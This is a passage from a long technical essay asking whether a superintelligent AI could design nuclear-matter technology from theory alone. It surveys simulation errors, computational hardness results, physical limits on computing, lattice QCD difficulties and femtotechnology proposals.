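|---|---|---|
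| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

To assess accuracy, titotal uses a 2006 paper by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev that compares calculated band gaps with measured ones. LDA is often wrong by a factor of two or more. A fast version of GW does much better but is still off by 20% or more for some materials. The full version occasionally matches the measured value, but it is off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals. titotal calls the original question a trick because nobody using these methods can guarantee accuracy to within 1%, however long the calculation runs.

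The errors are stronger evidence than the run times, because a 128-core machine is small. Today's most efficient supercomputers, if they drew a gigawatt in total, would be about ten million times faster and could finish the 19,000-year calculation in less than a day if the work divided perfectly among them. But they would get the same wrong answer for diamond, because the error comes from the approximation.

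Better theory can reduce the error in a calculated band gap. Part of the error for diamond arises because the calculation holds the atoms still. Real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, and this vibration narrows the gap. Physicists already knew the laws needed to work this out, so a better reasoner might well have corrected for it sooner.

Rough calculations are still useful. titotal describes how researchers who want a material with certain properties start with thousands of candidates, many of which nobody has ever made. A quick simulation eliminates perhaps 90% of them, a more computationally demanding one eliminates most of the rest, and the researchers make and test the few that remain. This saves a great deal of experimental work, but the final experiments are still necessary, partly because researchers can't learn the state of an actual specimen from an equation. A real block of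 silicon, for example, contains impurities and defects that affect its band gap.

### Better methods and easier problems

titotal anticipates the reply that a superintelligence would find better approximations, and doesn't rule it out. Machine learning already speeds up some calculations, for instance by supplying a good first guess at the electron density. A model that learns from DFT results inherits DFT's errors, but researchers are also trying to improve the interaction term itself, which could make the results more accurate. titotal's objection is to confidence on the subject. There is some mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given computing time, and nobody knows where it lies. Calling a reasoner superintelligent does not answer the question.

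Several readers brought up AlphaFold, the AI system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins after decades of slow progress with other methods. titotal replied that AlphaFold had shown the limit for proteins to be higher than people thought, and that success with one problem is little evidence of how hard another is. AlphaFold also had more relevant data to learn from, well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined. Physicists know of about 3,300 kinds of nucleus and have never measured an engineered nuclear structure, so a similar system would have to extrapolate far beyond its examples.

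The AI can also choose its problems, since a designer only has to predict how the material in the design behaves. For example, the long-term motion of three bodies under each other's gravity is often impossible to predict, so a sensible engineer avoids depending on it or makes small corrections along the way. Most engineering works this way, which substantially weakens any argument based on how hard it is to predict the behavior of arbitrary materials.

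Choosing designs that are easy to calculate helps less with nuclear matter than with chemistry. Chemists can choose among about ninety natural elements and an unlimited number of molecules, while a nuclear designer has only protons and neutrons and cannot adjust the force between them. Some nuclei are easier to calculate than others, particularly those in which the nucleons completely fill their available energy levels, but these are also among the most inert, which makes them poorly suited to a machine that needs parts that change.

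The boldest reply is that the AI would use a method that the model leaves out. titotal imagined an AI that must guess a password of up to ten characters on its first attempt, using only a week of chat with the person who set it. A reader objected that the AI would look for a flaw in the lock instead. Attackers have broken mathematically sound ciphers by timing the machines that ran them, and a proof that a task is intractable holds only under its assumptions. titotal agreed that hacking would be smarter, but pointed out that people can defend any plan, however absurd, by saying "it would figure something else out".

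A lock can have flaws that let someone get around it, because people design locks and make mistakes. Nobody designed the nucleus, so it has no such mistakes to exploit. When a calculation about matter is impossible, the only way around it is to make some of the matter and measure it. This can work very well, but it is an experiment, which software alone can't do.

### What the hardness proofs rule out

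Whether a clever enough method could always avoid exponential growth is a question in mathematics, and computer scientists have a partial answer. They call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, as the times for LDA and GW do. To study ground states, they write the energy as a sum,

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_m

in which each term involves at most k particles. The local Hamiltonian problem is to decide whether the ground-state energy lies below one given value or above another, with a promise that it does not lie between them.

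Alexei Kitaev proved that this problem is QMA-complete for k = 5. *Bosonic Quantum Computational Complexity* (2024) defines QMA as the class of problems that a quantum computer can verify efficiently when given a suitable quantum state as evidence. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Kempe, Kitaev and Regev later proved the same result for k = 2 in *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem*. With k = 1 the problem is easy, because each particle's lowest-energy state can be found separately.

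The problem remains hard in many versions meant to be more realistic. The catalogue *QMA-complete problems* (2012) includes versions on a flat grid and on a line, and one for fermions with forces between pairs. Fermions, which include electrons and nucleons, are particles that cannot share a state. *The complexity of antiferromagnetic interactions and 2D lattices* (2015) concludes that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for either quantum or ordinary computers. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

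Designing a nuclear device probably wouldn't require such an algorithm, because the theorems concern the worst case. *Improved Hardness Results for the Guided Local Hamiltonian Problem* (2022) argues only against an efficient method that works for all local Hamiltonians. In the proofs, the theorist chooses each interaction so that the ground state records the steps of a difficult computation, but nobody can choose the forces between nucleons that way. The theorems also describe how the difficulty grows as systems get larger, so they imply nothing about a nucleus with a fixed number of particles, such as twelve or two hundred.

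Small changes to the problem can greatly change its difficulty. Heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee, do well on chains of two-state particles, according to *The Local Hamiltonian problem on a line with eight states is QMA-complete* (2013). If each particle has eight states, the general problem is QMA-complete. Difficulty also depends on the spectral gap, the energy difference between the ground state and the next state up. *Importance of the spectral gap in estimating ground-state energies* (2020) examines the problem at extremely high precision and finds that its full difficulty appears only when the gap is exponentially small. Lead-208 has a gap of 2.6 MeV, which is mildly encouraging for calculating its properties.

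Physicists also tend to ask a different question from the one in the theorems. They want the energy per particle of one fixed material, which is a single number, and only the number of digits they need varies. *Computational Complexity of the Ground State Energy Density Problem* (2021) points out that the standard formulation does not capture such questions.

Physics also gives a reason to doubt that real nuclei are worst cases. If a nucleus's ground state were that hard to find, the nucleus itself would get stuck at a higher energy, as glass does. Most excited nuclei settle in a tiny fraction of a second. A quantum computer could in principle imitate the settling, but an ordinary computer might still need exponential time. The theorems therefore do not show that any particular nuclear design is beyond calculation, but they make it unlikely that a superintelligence could find one method that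 works for every kind of matter. It would probably need a separate shortcut for each kind, and some kinds may have none.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram makes a broader claim, which rests on his own conjecture and not on these theorems. He regards the behaviour of many systems as a computation that neither people nor AIs can complete with substantially less work than the system does, a property he calls computational irreducibility. He also thinks that such systems contain pockets of regularity where prediction is possible, and that science succeeds by finding them. His argument gives no way to tell in advance whether a given nuclear structure lies in such a pocket.

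### The physical ceilings on computing

Without a shortcut, an AI could try to manage with sheer computing power. Physics sets limits on that as well. Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued in 1961 that a computer must release heat whenever it performs a step that loses information. For erasing one bit at absolute temperature T, the minimum is

kT ln 2

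where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine drawing one gigawatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an entry in an online notebook, calls the result "somewhat disputed", although engineers commonly use it as a yardstick.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to calculation itself. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and need not release heat, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. But real machines make errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

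Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its ground state needs a time of at least

t ≥ h / 4E

to change into a completely distinct state, where h is Planck's constant. Over a long sequence of states, the maximum rate is half as fast, which works out at about 3 × 10³³ steps a second for each joule. The energy here is what the machine contains, not what it uses up.

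Lloyd applied the faster rate to one kilogram of matter, counting all of its mass as energy by Einstein's E = mc², and obtained 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He says such a computer is very unlikely. If it used all its possible memory, it would be a plasma at about half a billion degrees. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if it stored one bit on each nucleus and calculated at the speed of electrical interactions between atoms.

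These speed limits may have exceptions. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed theoretical systems whose computing speed becomes arbitrarily large compared with their energy. He concluded that a real limit requires further assumptions, such as bounds on information density and signal speed. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still treats the Margolus–Levitin bound as a limit on the total number of logical operations. Jordan's objection affects the exact value of the limit, and today's computers are far below it.

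Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, gives about 10¹³ operations per joule for present chips. A large AI data centre drawing a gigawatt would then perform about 10²² operations a second. That rate is generous for physics calculations, because AI chips reach it using very low-precision numbers. Supercomputers doing full-precision arithmetic manage around a hundredth as many operations per joule. Forethought assumes that one low-precision operation erases about ten bits, in which case Landauer's limit would allow some 3.5 million times as many operations per joule as the data centre performs. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would be 10¹⁸ times as fast as the data centre.

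All this room makes surprisingly little difference to an exact quantum calculation. Suppose that a computer spends a week on a set of two-state particles, needs only one operation for each number in the wavefunction, and never runs out of memory:

| Computer | Operations per second | Particles it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt AI data centre | 10²² | 92 |
| Same power at Landauer's limit | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 114 |
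| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 152 |
| One kilogram with all its mass as usable energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 187 |

The rows count different kinds of operation, since one multiplication takes many elementary logical steps, but a thousandfold discrepancy changes the result by only ten particles. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which would be enough for 398 particles. Exponential growth in the number of operations therefore limits brute-force calculation long before thermodynamics does.

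### How much better software and chips could get

The kilogram computers are thought experiments, while Forethought asks how far real AI systems might improve. It measures progress by how many factors of ten (orders of magnitude) effective computing grows, whether through better software, better chips or more chips.

The note estimates that better software could improve efficiency by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and the note assumes that training a future model, which it calls GPT-6, would take 10²⁹. Making each of the model's operations as useful as one of the brain's would therefore save five orders of magnitude. Learning from better material and improving on the brain's methods would add another 4 to 10.

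Chips could do about 100 times as much computation per unit of energy as today's with present technology, and about a million times as much near Landauer's limit, or more if reversible computing becomes practical. Building more chips could multiply total computation by another 100,000, using energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply it by a further billion.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that a sudden jump of this size is unlikely. Neural circuits have been evolving for half a billion years, and AI researchers have arrived at similar solutions, which the essay treats as evidence that no vastly better design remains to be found. New chips take months or years to produce. Reversible computers would probably be more efficient but larger, slower or more sensitive to noise. Some of the essay's arithmetic is out of date, because it assumes the world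 has fewer than a million high-end AI chips. But its main point about speed is compatible with Forethought's figures, which describe where progress might eventually stop, not how much an AI could gain in a week. The two do disagree about software, and neither has direct evidence about undiscovered designs.

The software estimate measures how efficiently an AI learns, so it does not imply that programs for solving Schrödinger's equation in nuclear physics could run a trillion times faster. A more capable AI might find ways to speed up those programs, but the estimate can't be used to predict by how much.

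Even if the full 18 orders of magnitude from software and chips applied to physics calculations, the benefit would depend on the method. An exact calculation could include about sixty more two-state particles. GW, whose computation grows as N⁴, could handle about 30,000 times as many electrons as before, and LDA a million times as many, but both would make the same errors in band gaps as they do now. More computing power is therefore most useful to an AI that already has an approximation it can trust. For matter that nobody has measured, the AI would have to show from theory alone that the approximation is reliable.

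## Calculating nuclei from the theory of the strong force

Calculating nuclei from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, is hard. When quarks collide at very high energy, the force between them is weak, and physicists can calculate its effects as a series of shrinking corrections. At the energies typical of a nucleon, the force is so strong that the corrections don't shrink, so physicists instead use lattice QCD, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points and evaluates the theory numerically. Durr and Fodor (2010), in *Lattice QCD at the physical point*, call it the only known systematic technique for solving the equations.

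### From a grid to a particle's mass

Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009), in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, used lattice QCD to calculate the masses of the nucleon and other light particles made of quarks. The calculation started from first principles but still needed three measured masses to set its inputs, which were the strength of the force, one mass shared by the up and down quarks, and the mass of the strange quark. Nobody can isolate a quark to weigh it, so they adjusted the quark masses until the calculated masses of the pion and the kaon matched the measured ones. QCD yields only ratios of masses, so they used the measured mass of a third particle to set the scale in MeV.

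The next step is sampling. Quantum theory requires an average over every possible configuration, or arrangement, of the gluon field. Physicists treat time as an imaginary number, which gives each configuration a positive weight e^(−S), where the action S is a number calculated from the fields. The computer can then draw configurations at random in proportion to their weights.

Sampling avoids the enormous storage that an exact wavefunction would need. In *Two-nucleon scattering amplitudes at light quark masses from lattice QCD*, Baeza-Ballesteros, Baião-Raposo and colleagues (2026) used a grid with 64 points along each direction of space and 192 along time, about 50 million in all. Each link between neighbouring points carries a 3 × 3 matrix representing the gluons there, so one configuration takes about 1.6 billion numbers. They needed only 265 configurations.

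The most demanding part is including the quark–antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish. Physicists at first left them out. They spent almost 20 years on a thorough calculation of this simplified kind, and the calculated masses were still wrong by about 10%, according to Dürr and colleagues. As with the band gaps of crystals, more computing could not remove an error that came from the approximation.

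To find an energy, the computer creates a particle at one time, removes it a time t later, and averages the result over the configurations. The average is a sum of fading terms, one for each state the particle can be in:

C(t) = A₀ e^(−E₀t) + A₁ e^(−E₁t) + …

States with more energy fade faster, so after a long enough time only the lowest-energy state is left, and the rate at which C(t) falls gives that state's energy. Physicists measure t in femtometres, where one femtometre is the time light takes to cross that distance, and divide energies in MeV by 197 to convert them to inverse femtometres.

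The last step is to remove the effects of the grid. Dürr and colleagues repeated the work with spacings of about 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 fm and extrapolated to a spacing of zero. They also had to make the box large enough that its edges didn't noticeably affect the particle. Light quarks take much more computing to simulate than heavy ones, so they used quarks heavier than the real ones and extrapolated down to the real masses. The heaviness of the quarks is usually described by the resulting pion mass, which is about 135 to 140 MeV in nature and was about 190 MeV at its lowest in their simulations.

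### What it has achieved for single particles

Dürr and colleagues calculated a nucleon mass of 936 MeV, with a statistical error of 25 MeV and a systematic error of 22 MeV. The measured value is 939 MeV. They calculated eight other masses from the same inputs, and all nine agree with experiment to within about one standard error. About 95% of a nucleon's mass is the energy of the quarks and gluons confined inside it. Dürr and Fodor later ran simulations at the real quark masses, so they no longer had to extrapolate to them, and determined the masses of the light quarks to better than 2%.

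A harder test is the difference in mass between the neutron and the proton, which is only 0.14% of either mass. Borsanyi, Durr and colleagues (2014), in *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference*, had to add electromagnetism to the simulation and give the up and down quarks separate masses. The electrical effect was so small that they made electromagnetism about 14 times stronger than it is, then interpolated back to its true strength. The unequal quark masses make the neutron heavier by 2.52 ± 0.29 MeV, and electromagnetism makes the proton heavier by 1.00 ± 0.16 MeV. The net difference is 1.51 ± 0.28 MeV, compared with a measured value of 1.29 MeV. Romiti (2022), in *The neutron-proton mass difference*, obtained 1.73 ± 0.69 MeV using different simulations and a different treatment of the electrical effect.

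Borsanyi and colleagues also calculated mass differences between rarer particles that experimenters had measured less precisely or not at all. This is good evidence that software can calculate new quantities from QCD once it has the inputs. But all these results describe single particles, and nuclear technology depends on how nucleons bind together.

### Two nucleons

The simplest nucleus with more than one nucleon is the deuteron, which is a proton and a neutron bound together. Pulling them apart takes 2.2 MeV, about 0.1% of the deuteron's mass-energy. Two neutrons also attract each other, but not quite strongly enough to stay together.

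For years, the lattice results for both pairs were probably wrong. Several groups, using pion masses of 300 to 800 MeV, found both pairs bound, often deeply. Wagman (2025) describes the cause in *Quantum fluctuations of quarks and gluons in nuclei*. The groups used one recipe to create the two nucleons, with all the quarks at a single point, and another to remove them. When the recipes match, every term in C(t) is positive, and the estimated energy can approach the true one only from above. When they differ, some terms can be negative and partly cancel the others, so C(t) can fall at a steady but misleading rate.

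Later groups used matching recipes and found no bound pairs. *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass* (2025) concludes that the earlier researchers most likely misread such a cancellation, and that other calculations built on their results are no longer reliable. Wagman is more cautious, because the newer method gives only an upper limit on the lowest energy and so cannot strictly rule out a deeper state.

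This history shows the risk of doing without experiments. The early groups had checked their work carefully. Their results agreed between two ways of creating the nucleons and between boxes of different sizes, and an effective theory tuned to their results for two and three nucleons correctly predicted their result for four. All these checks supported a conclusion that most specialists now reject. No experiment could have corrected it, because nobody can make heavy quarks of this kind in a laboratory. An AI designing unfamiliar nuclear matter would also have no experiment to correct its mistakes until somebody made some of that matter.

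Recent calculations use quark masses much closer to the real ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Two-nucleon systems at mπ ≈ 292 MeV from lattice QCD*, found neither pair bound at that pion mass. Baeza-Ballesteros and colleagues went down to a pion mass of 200 MeV, the closest anyone had come to the real masses in a full calculation of how two nucleons scatter. They report a binding momentum, which is positive for a bound pair and negative when the attraction is too weak to bind it. For the deuteron, it was −35 ± 13 MeV at a pion mass of 280 MeV and −22 ± 16 MeV at 200 MeV. The measured value is +46 MeV. The trend is in the right direction, but the error at 200 MeV is too large to settle whether the deuteron is bound.

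In the companion letter *Quark-mass dependence of two-nucleon scattering*, Baeza-Ballesteros, Baião-Raposo and colleagues (2026) used effective theory to connect these results with the real world. They estimate that the deuteron would become unbound at a pion mass near 220 MeV. It should therefore be barely bound at 200 MeV, but the lattice result slightly favours an unbound deuteron. They suggest that the mismatch could come from chance, the grid spacing, or terms missing from the effective theory. Both of their light-pion simulations used the same grid spacing, so they could not extrapolate to zero spacing. Their curve uses the deuteron's measured properties as input, so it does not predict them.

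Chakraborty, Chavez and colleagues (2026), in *Quark-Mass Dependence of Light-Nuclei Masses from Lattice QCD*, calculated at the real quark masses. Their lowest energy for a proton and a neutron is consistent with a shallow bound state, though they say a definitive answer needs a fuller analysis. One difficulty is that attraction lowers the energy of two nucleons in a small box even if they would separate in open space. Their box was about 4.9 fm wide, and the wavefunction of a real deuteron fades over about 4.3 fm, so a deuteron barely fits. They found bound pairs with heavy valence quarks, which most other recent groups have not. Noise obscured their signals for helium-3 and helium-4 at the real masses.

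| Pion mass | Calculation | Are a proton and a neutron bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 292 MeV | Zhang and colleagues | No |
| 280 MeV | Baeza-Ballesteros and colleagues | Probably not |
| 200 MeV | Baeza-Ballesteros and colleagues | Unclear, leaning towards no |
| 140 MeV | Chakraborty and colleagues | Consistent with yes, not definitive |
| 135–140 MeV (nature) | Measurement | Yes, by 2.2 MeV |

HAL QCD, a Japanese-led collaboration, uses another method, which extracts the force between two nucleons as a function of distance. *Lattice QCD and Baryon-Baryon Interactions* (2024) explains that the collaboration still needed results at the real quark masses to test whether the method reproduces the deuteron correctly. *Lattice gauge ensembles and data management* (2025) reports that the collaboration had generated 1,600 suitable configurations, about 80 terabytes, and was still analysing them.

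None of these groups has calculated the deuteron's binding energy at the real quark masses with all the errors under control.

### Why the signal fades

The main obstacle is random noise in the sampled average. Giorgio Parisi and Peter Lepage worked out its size in the 1980s. For one nucleon of mass m_N, the average C(t) falls as e^(−m_N t). The scatter between individual samples depends on the average of the square of C, which involves three quarks and three antiquarks. These could form a nucleon and an antinucleon, with a total mass of about 1,880 MeV, or three pions, with a total mass of about 410 MeV. The lightest combination fades most slowly, so the squared scatter falls as e^(−3m_π t) and the scatter as e^(−3m_π t/2), where m_π is the pion mass. The signal therefore fades much faster than the noise.

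With A nucleons and N samples, the ratio is roughly

signal / noise ≈ √N × exp[−A(m_N − 3m_π/2)t]

and setting it to 1 gives the number of samples needed just to detect the signal:

N ≈ exp[2A(m_N − 3m_π/2)t]

At the real nucleon and pion masses, m_N − 3m_π/2 is about 730 MeV, or 3.7 per femtometre. For t = 2 fm, the calculation requires about 3 million samples for a single nucleon, 10¹³ for a deuteron, and 10²⁶ for helium-4. If the formula held all the way to lead-208, it would require about 10¹³⁴⁰ samples.

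Suppose a gigawatt data centre performing 10²² operations a second needed only one operation for each number in a configuration of the size described above. The samples for helium-4 would take about half a million years, and those for the deuteron less than two seconds. Both times are underestimates, because generating and analysing a real configuration takes far more than one operation per number.

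Two femtometres is also much too short a time. The lowest state stands out only when t is much longer than 197 MeV·fm divided by the energy gap to the next state. That gap is hundreds of MeV for a single nucleon but typically a few MeV for nuclei. Wagman estimates that a clean result would need a time of hundreds of femtometres, but the signal in feasible calculations lasts only a few. *Towards grounding nuclear physics in QCD* (2019) reports that noise swamped two-nucleon signals before 2 fm, even with heavy quarks.

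Many groups used quarks heavier than real ones because they reduce the noise. At a pion mass of 800 MeV, the exponent is about half as large, and the deuteron at 2 fm needs about 10⁷ samples instead of 10¹³. But the results don't describe real nuclei.

*Nuclear matrix elements from lattice QCD for electroweak and beyond-Standard-Model processes* (2020) lists another difficulty, the number of ways to pair the quarks created at the start with those removed at the end. A simple count gives 36 for a deuteron and 518,400 for helium-4. Better algorithms avoid repeating most of this work, so this problem has been easier to reduce than the noise.

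### Ways to reduce the noise

The formula applies to late times and to the simplest use of the samples, and physicists have found several ways to do better. The most successful is to create the nucleons in many different ways and combine the results so that the unwanted states cancel. Baeza-Ballesteros and colleagues used this method to determine the energy from earlier times, before the noise becomes too large, but the noise still grows at the same rate.

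Another technique moves the variables being averaged over into the complex numbers, in a way that preserves the average but reduces the scatter. Wagman reports improvements of several orders of magnitude in simplified two-dimensional theories. Large gains have been harder to achieve in three or more dimensions, and calculations of real nuclei require four.

Wagman's own proposal uses the Lanczos algorithm, a standard way to find the most important eigenvalues of a huge matrix. Advancing one time step on the grid amounts to multiplying by such a matrix, so C(t) already contains the data the algorithm needs. For a gap of 2 MeV and a grid spacing of 0.064 fm, the usual method reduces the error from unwanted states by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 fm of time. The formula Wagman gives implies that Lanczos, with perfect data, would achieve the same reduction every 1.3 fm.

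That is an enormous gain from mathematics alone, and a superintelligence might find more like it. However, this guarantee assumes noiseless data. Noise in real data produces spurious energies, which physicists have to identify and discard. The method also gives upper and lower limits on an energy, so it could help resolve disputes like the one about heavy quarks.

### Dense matter and the sign problem

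Goertzel's degenerate matter would be a bulk material, which lattice QCD has even more trouble simulating than a handful of nucleons. To simulate it, physicists add a term to the action that favours quarks over antiquarks. *Life Outside the Golden Window* (2017) explains that this makes the action a complex number. The weight e^(−S) is then no longer positive, so the computer cannot use it as a probability for sampling. Physicists call this the sign problem.

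They can sample by the size of each weight and restore the signs afterwards, but the positive and negative contributions then cancel almost completely. The remainder shrinks exponentially as the volume grows or the temperature falls, so the number of samples must grow exponentially. Similar cancellations cause noise in calculations of single nuclei. *Sign Problems in Quantum Field Theory* (2020) describes this noise as less severe in practice, since it has not prevented accurate calculations of particle masses.

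Troyer and Wiese proved in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* that the sign problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, such as finding a delivery route shorter than a given length. A general solution to the sign problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible, so Troyer and Wiese consider a general solution almost certainly unattainable.

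This result, like the hardness results for ground states, concerns the worst case, and its proof relies on magnetic systems called spin glasses. *Sign Problem in Quantum Monte Carlo Simulation* (2022) points out that many models have a mild sign problem or none, and ordinary computers can simulate them efficiently. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) notes that there is no known general test for telling hard cases from easy ones. Nobody has shown that dense QCD is a hard case, so a special method for it may exist.

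### Starting from nucleons instead of quarks

Physicists today usually calculate real nuclei starting from nucleons and pions. Chiral effective theory describes the force between nucleons at longer distances as an exchange of pions and uses constants to represent the rest. "Chiral" refers to an approximate symmetry of QCD that limits which terms can appear. The theory arranges these terms by powers of a ratio, the typical momentum of the nucleons divided by the momentum at which the theory breaks down. In ordinary nuclei the ratio is roughly a third, so each further order should reduce the error about threefold. Higher orders also add more constants and forces that act only when three nucleons are close together.

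Physicists determine most of these constants by fitting them to measurements, such as the angles at which nucleons scatter and the energies of light nuclei. They then solve a Schrödinger equation for the nucleons, which avoids the difficulties of sampling quarks and gluons. The computation still grows quickly with the number of particles, but good approximations exist for many nuclei. Theorists have even obtained Hoyle's state of carbon this way.

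One of the most demanding calculations is for lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. The extra neutrons form a thin skin around the nucleus, whose thickness is the difference between the radii of the neutron and proton distributions. The thickness depends on how strongly neutron-rich matter resists compression, which also helps determine the size of neutron stars. Hu and colleagues, in *Ab initio predictions link the neutron skin of 208Pb to nuclear forces* (2021), began with about a billion sets of constants and discarded those that disagreed with data on scattering and light nuclei, which left 34. They weighted each remaining set by how well it fitted calcium-48, then used the sets to calculate lead-208. They found a 68% probability that the skin is between 0.14 and 0.20 fm thick.

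The PREX experiment at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia measured the skin by scattering electrons from lead, and obtained 0.28 ± 0.07 fm. This is thicker than predicted, but not by enough to refute the prediction. A sister experiment on calcium-48, CREX, suggests a thin skin. *The Symmetry Energy* (2022) shows that current theories cannot match both results at once, and says the fault may lie in the nuclear forces or in the experiments. The measured thicknesses also depend on theory. According to *Constraining Nuclear Matter from Finite Nuclei* (2026), each experiment measured a single quantity, which the experimenters converted into a thickness using nuclear models.

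Hu and colleagues thus calculated a property of a heavy nucleus from data on much lighter ones, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.03 fm. This is encouraging for designs that use nuclei resembling known ones, but less so for unfamiliar structures, because the same expansion may fail when nucleons are packed much more tightly. A structure made mostly of neutrons would also depend on the force between three neutrons, which experiments constrain poorly.

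Lattice QCD could in principle supply the constants that nobody has measured. An AI could calculate the properties of two or three nucleons from QCD, fit the effective theory to the results, and use it for larger structures without new experiments. Baeza-Ballesteros and colleagues have taken a first step by fitting an effective theory to measured values and their own lattice results. They tried two standard ways of ordering the theory's terms, which gave broadly similar results for the deuteron but disagreed significantly for two neutrons. This is the most credible route for software alone, but it has not yet gone beyond two nucleons.

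### Neural networks and quantum computers

Machine learning can help with several steps of this calculation. For example, a neural network can represent the wavefunction of a nucleus with far fewer numbers than a full grid would need. The program adjusts the network to lower the calculated energy, which can never fall below the true ground-state energy for the chosen forces. A lower energy is therefore always a better estimate, so the program doesn't need known examples to learn from, as AlphaFold did. In 2022 Alessandro Lovato and colleagues used such networks to calculate helium-4 and oxygen-16 with a simplified nuclear force. Better networks could extend this to larger nuclei and more realistic forces. They cannot correct errors in the forces, because the energy they minimise is calculated from constants that physicists put in.

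Other researchers train networks to generate configurations for lattice QCD. With the standard algorithms, each new configuration resembles the last, and more closely as the grid gets finer. A trained network can propose configurations that are nearly independent of each other. A test then accepts or rejects each one so that the sample still follows the correct weights. Ryan Abbott and colleagues tried this on QCD itself in 2022, on a very small grid.

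This could make each sample take much less computation, but the noise formula would still require as many independent samples. *Machine learning for lattice QCD* (2026) describes ordinary signal-to-noise problems as the most common computational difficulty in the field and explains that the noise grows exponentially however physicists create the nucleon. To reduce the noise, a network would have to change what the computer averages, for instance by finding a good shift into the complex numbers.

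A quantum computer would remove the noise problem altogether, according to *Sign Problems in Quantum Field Theory*. It represents the quantum state directly, so the program does not have to recover a tiny average from large contributions that cancel. It could also simulate a nuclear reaction in real time, a task for which ordinary sampling has a severe sign problem.

The quantum computer would have to be very large. It needs to store the grid at only one moment, but the spatial grid that Baeza-Ballesteros and colleagues used has about 790,000 links. The gluon matrix on each link takes eight numbers, so with just three qubits per number, the gluons alone would need about 19 million qubits. Correcting errors could multiply this by hundreds or more. A coarser grid would need fewer qubits, but the largest machines in 2025 had at most a few thousand physical qubits.

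The number of operations is another obstacle, though estimates of it have fallen dramatically. In 2024 Mason Rhodes, Michael Kreshchuk and Shivesh Pathak published algorithms for theories like QCD that cut one measure of total work, the number of qubits multiplied by the running time, by up to 25 orders of magnitude compared with older methods. They did this by reasoning alone, which supports the view that a better mind could greatly reduce the computation needed for some of these calculations. Nobody has yet built a machine that can run the algorithms. The program also has to start with a state close to the nucleus being studied, and finding that state may be the hardest part for an unfamiliar structure.

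## Whether stable structures of nuclear matter could exist

An AI could build only with arrangements of nuclear matter that hold together, however well it could calculate their properties. Nuclei hold together, but they are small, roundish drops, and a machine needs parts of other shapes. Several writers have proposed such parts, and fairly simple physics is enough to test most of their ideas.

### Rods, quarks and neutron matter

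The most detailed designs come from Alexander Bolonkin, an aerospace engineer. In *Femtotechnology* (2010), he described strings, sheets, tubes and nets of protons and neutrons, which he named AB-Matter. The simplest is a string one nucleon wide. A million kilometres of it would weigh about a gram, and he expected it to slip between the nuclei of ordinary matter, so that someone sitting at home could push it through a human body or into the interior of Mars. In a journal article with the same main title, *Femtotechnology* (2010), he also promised invisibility and protection from nuclear explosions.

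Readers objected that nuclei with more than about 92 protons are unstable. Bolonkin replied that stability depends on how the nucleons are joined, just as carbon atoms can form coal or a nanotube depending on their arrangement. He argued that the electric repulsion between protons would stretch a string of nucleons and stop it from curling into an ordinary nucleus.

Hugo de Garis proposed computing with quarks, which carry a kind of charge that physicists call colour. It comes in three types, red, green and blue. In his scheme, a red quark stands for 1 and a blue quark for 0, and a quark changes from one to the other by absorbing a gluon. He showed how sequences of these events could act as the logic gates NOT, OR and AND. Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014) summarises his estimate that such technology would have a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times the performance of nanotechnology.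 If components were a million times smaller in each direction, 10¹⁸ times as many would fit into the same volume, and signals between them would take a millionth of the time.

De Garis himself called the scheme's use of isolated quarks "unphysical and unrealistic", because pulling a quark out of a nucleon takes so much energy that new particles form instead. Leaving the quarks inside the nucleon doesn't help, because their colours mix so evenly that no particular quark is red or blue, and a bit stored as colour has no definite value. The speed is also a problem. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a component that switches in the time light takes to cross a femtometre must contain about 310 MeV, roughly the energy that turns a nucleon into its first excited state, which decays in about 10⁻²³ seconds.

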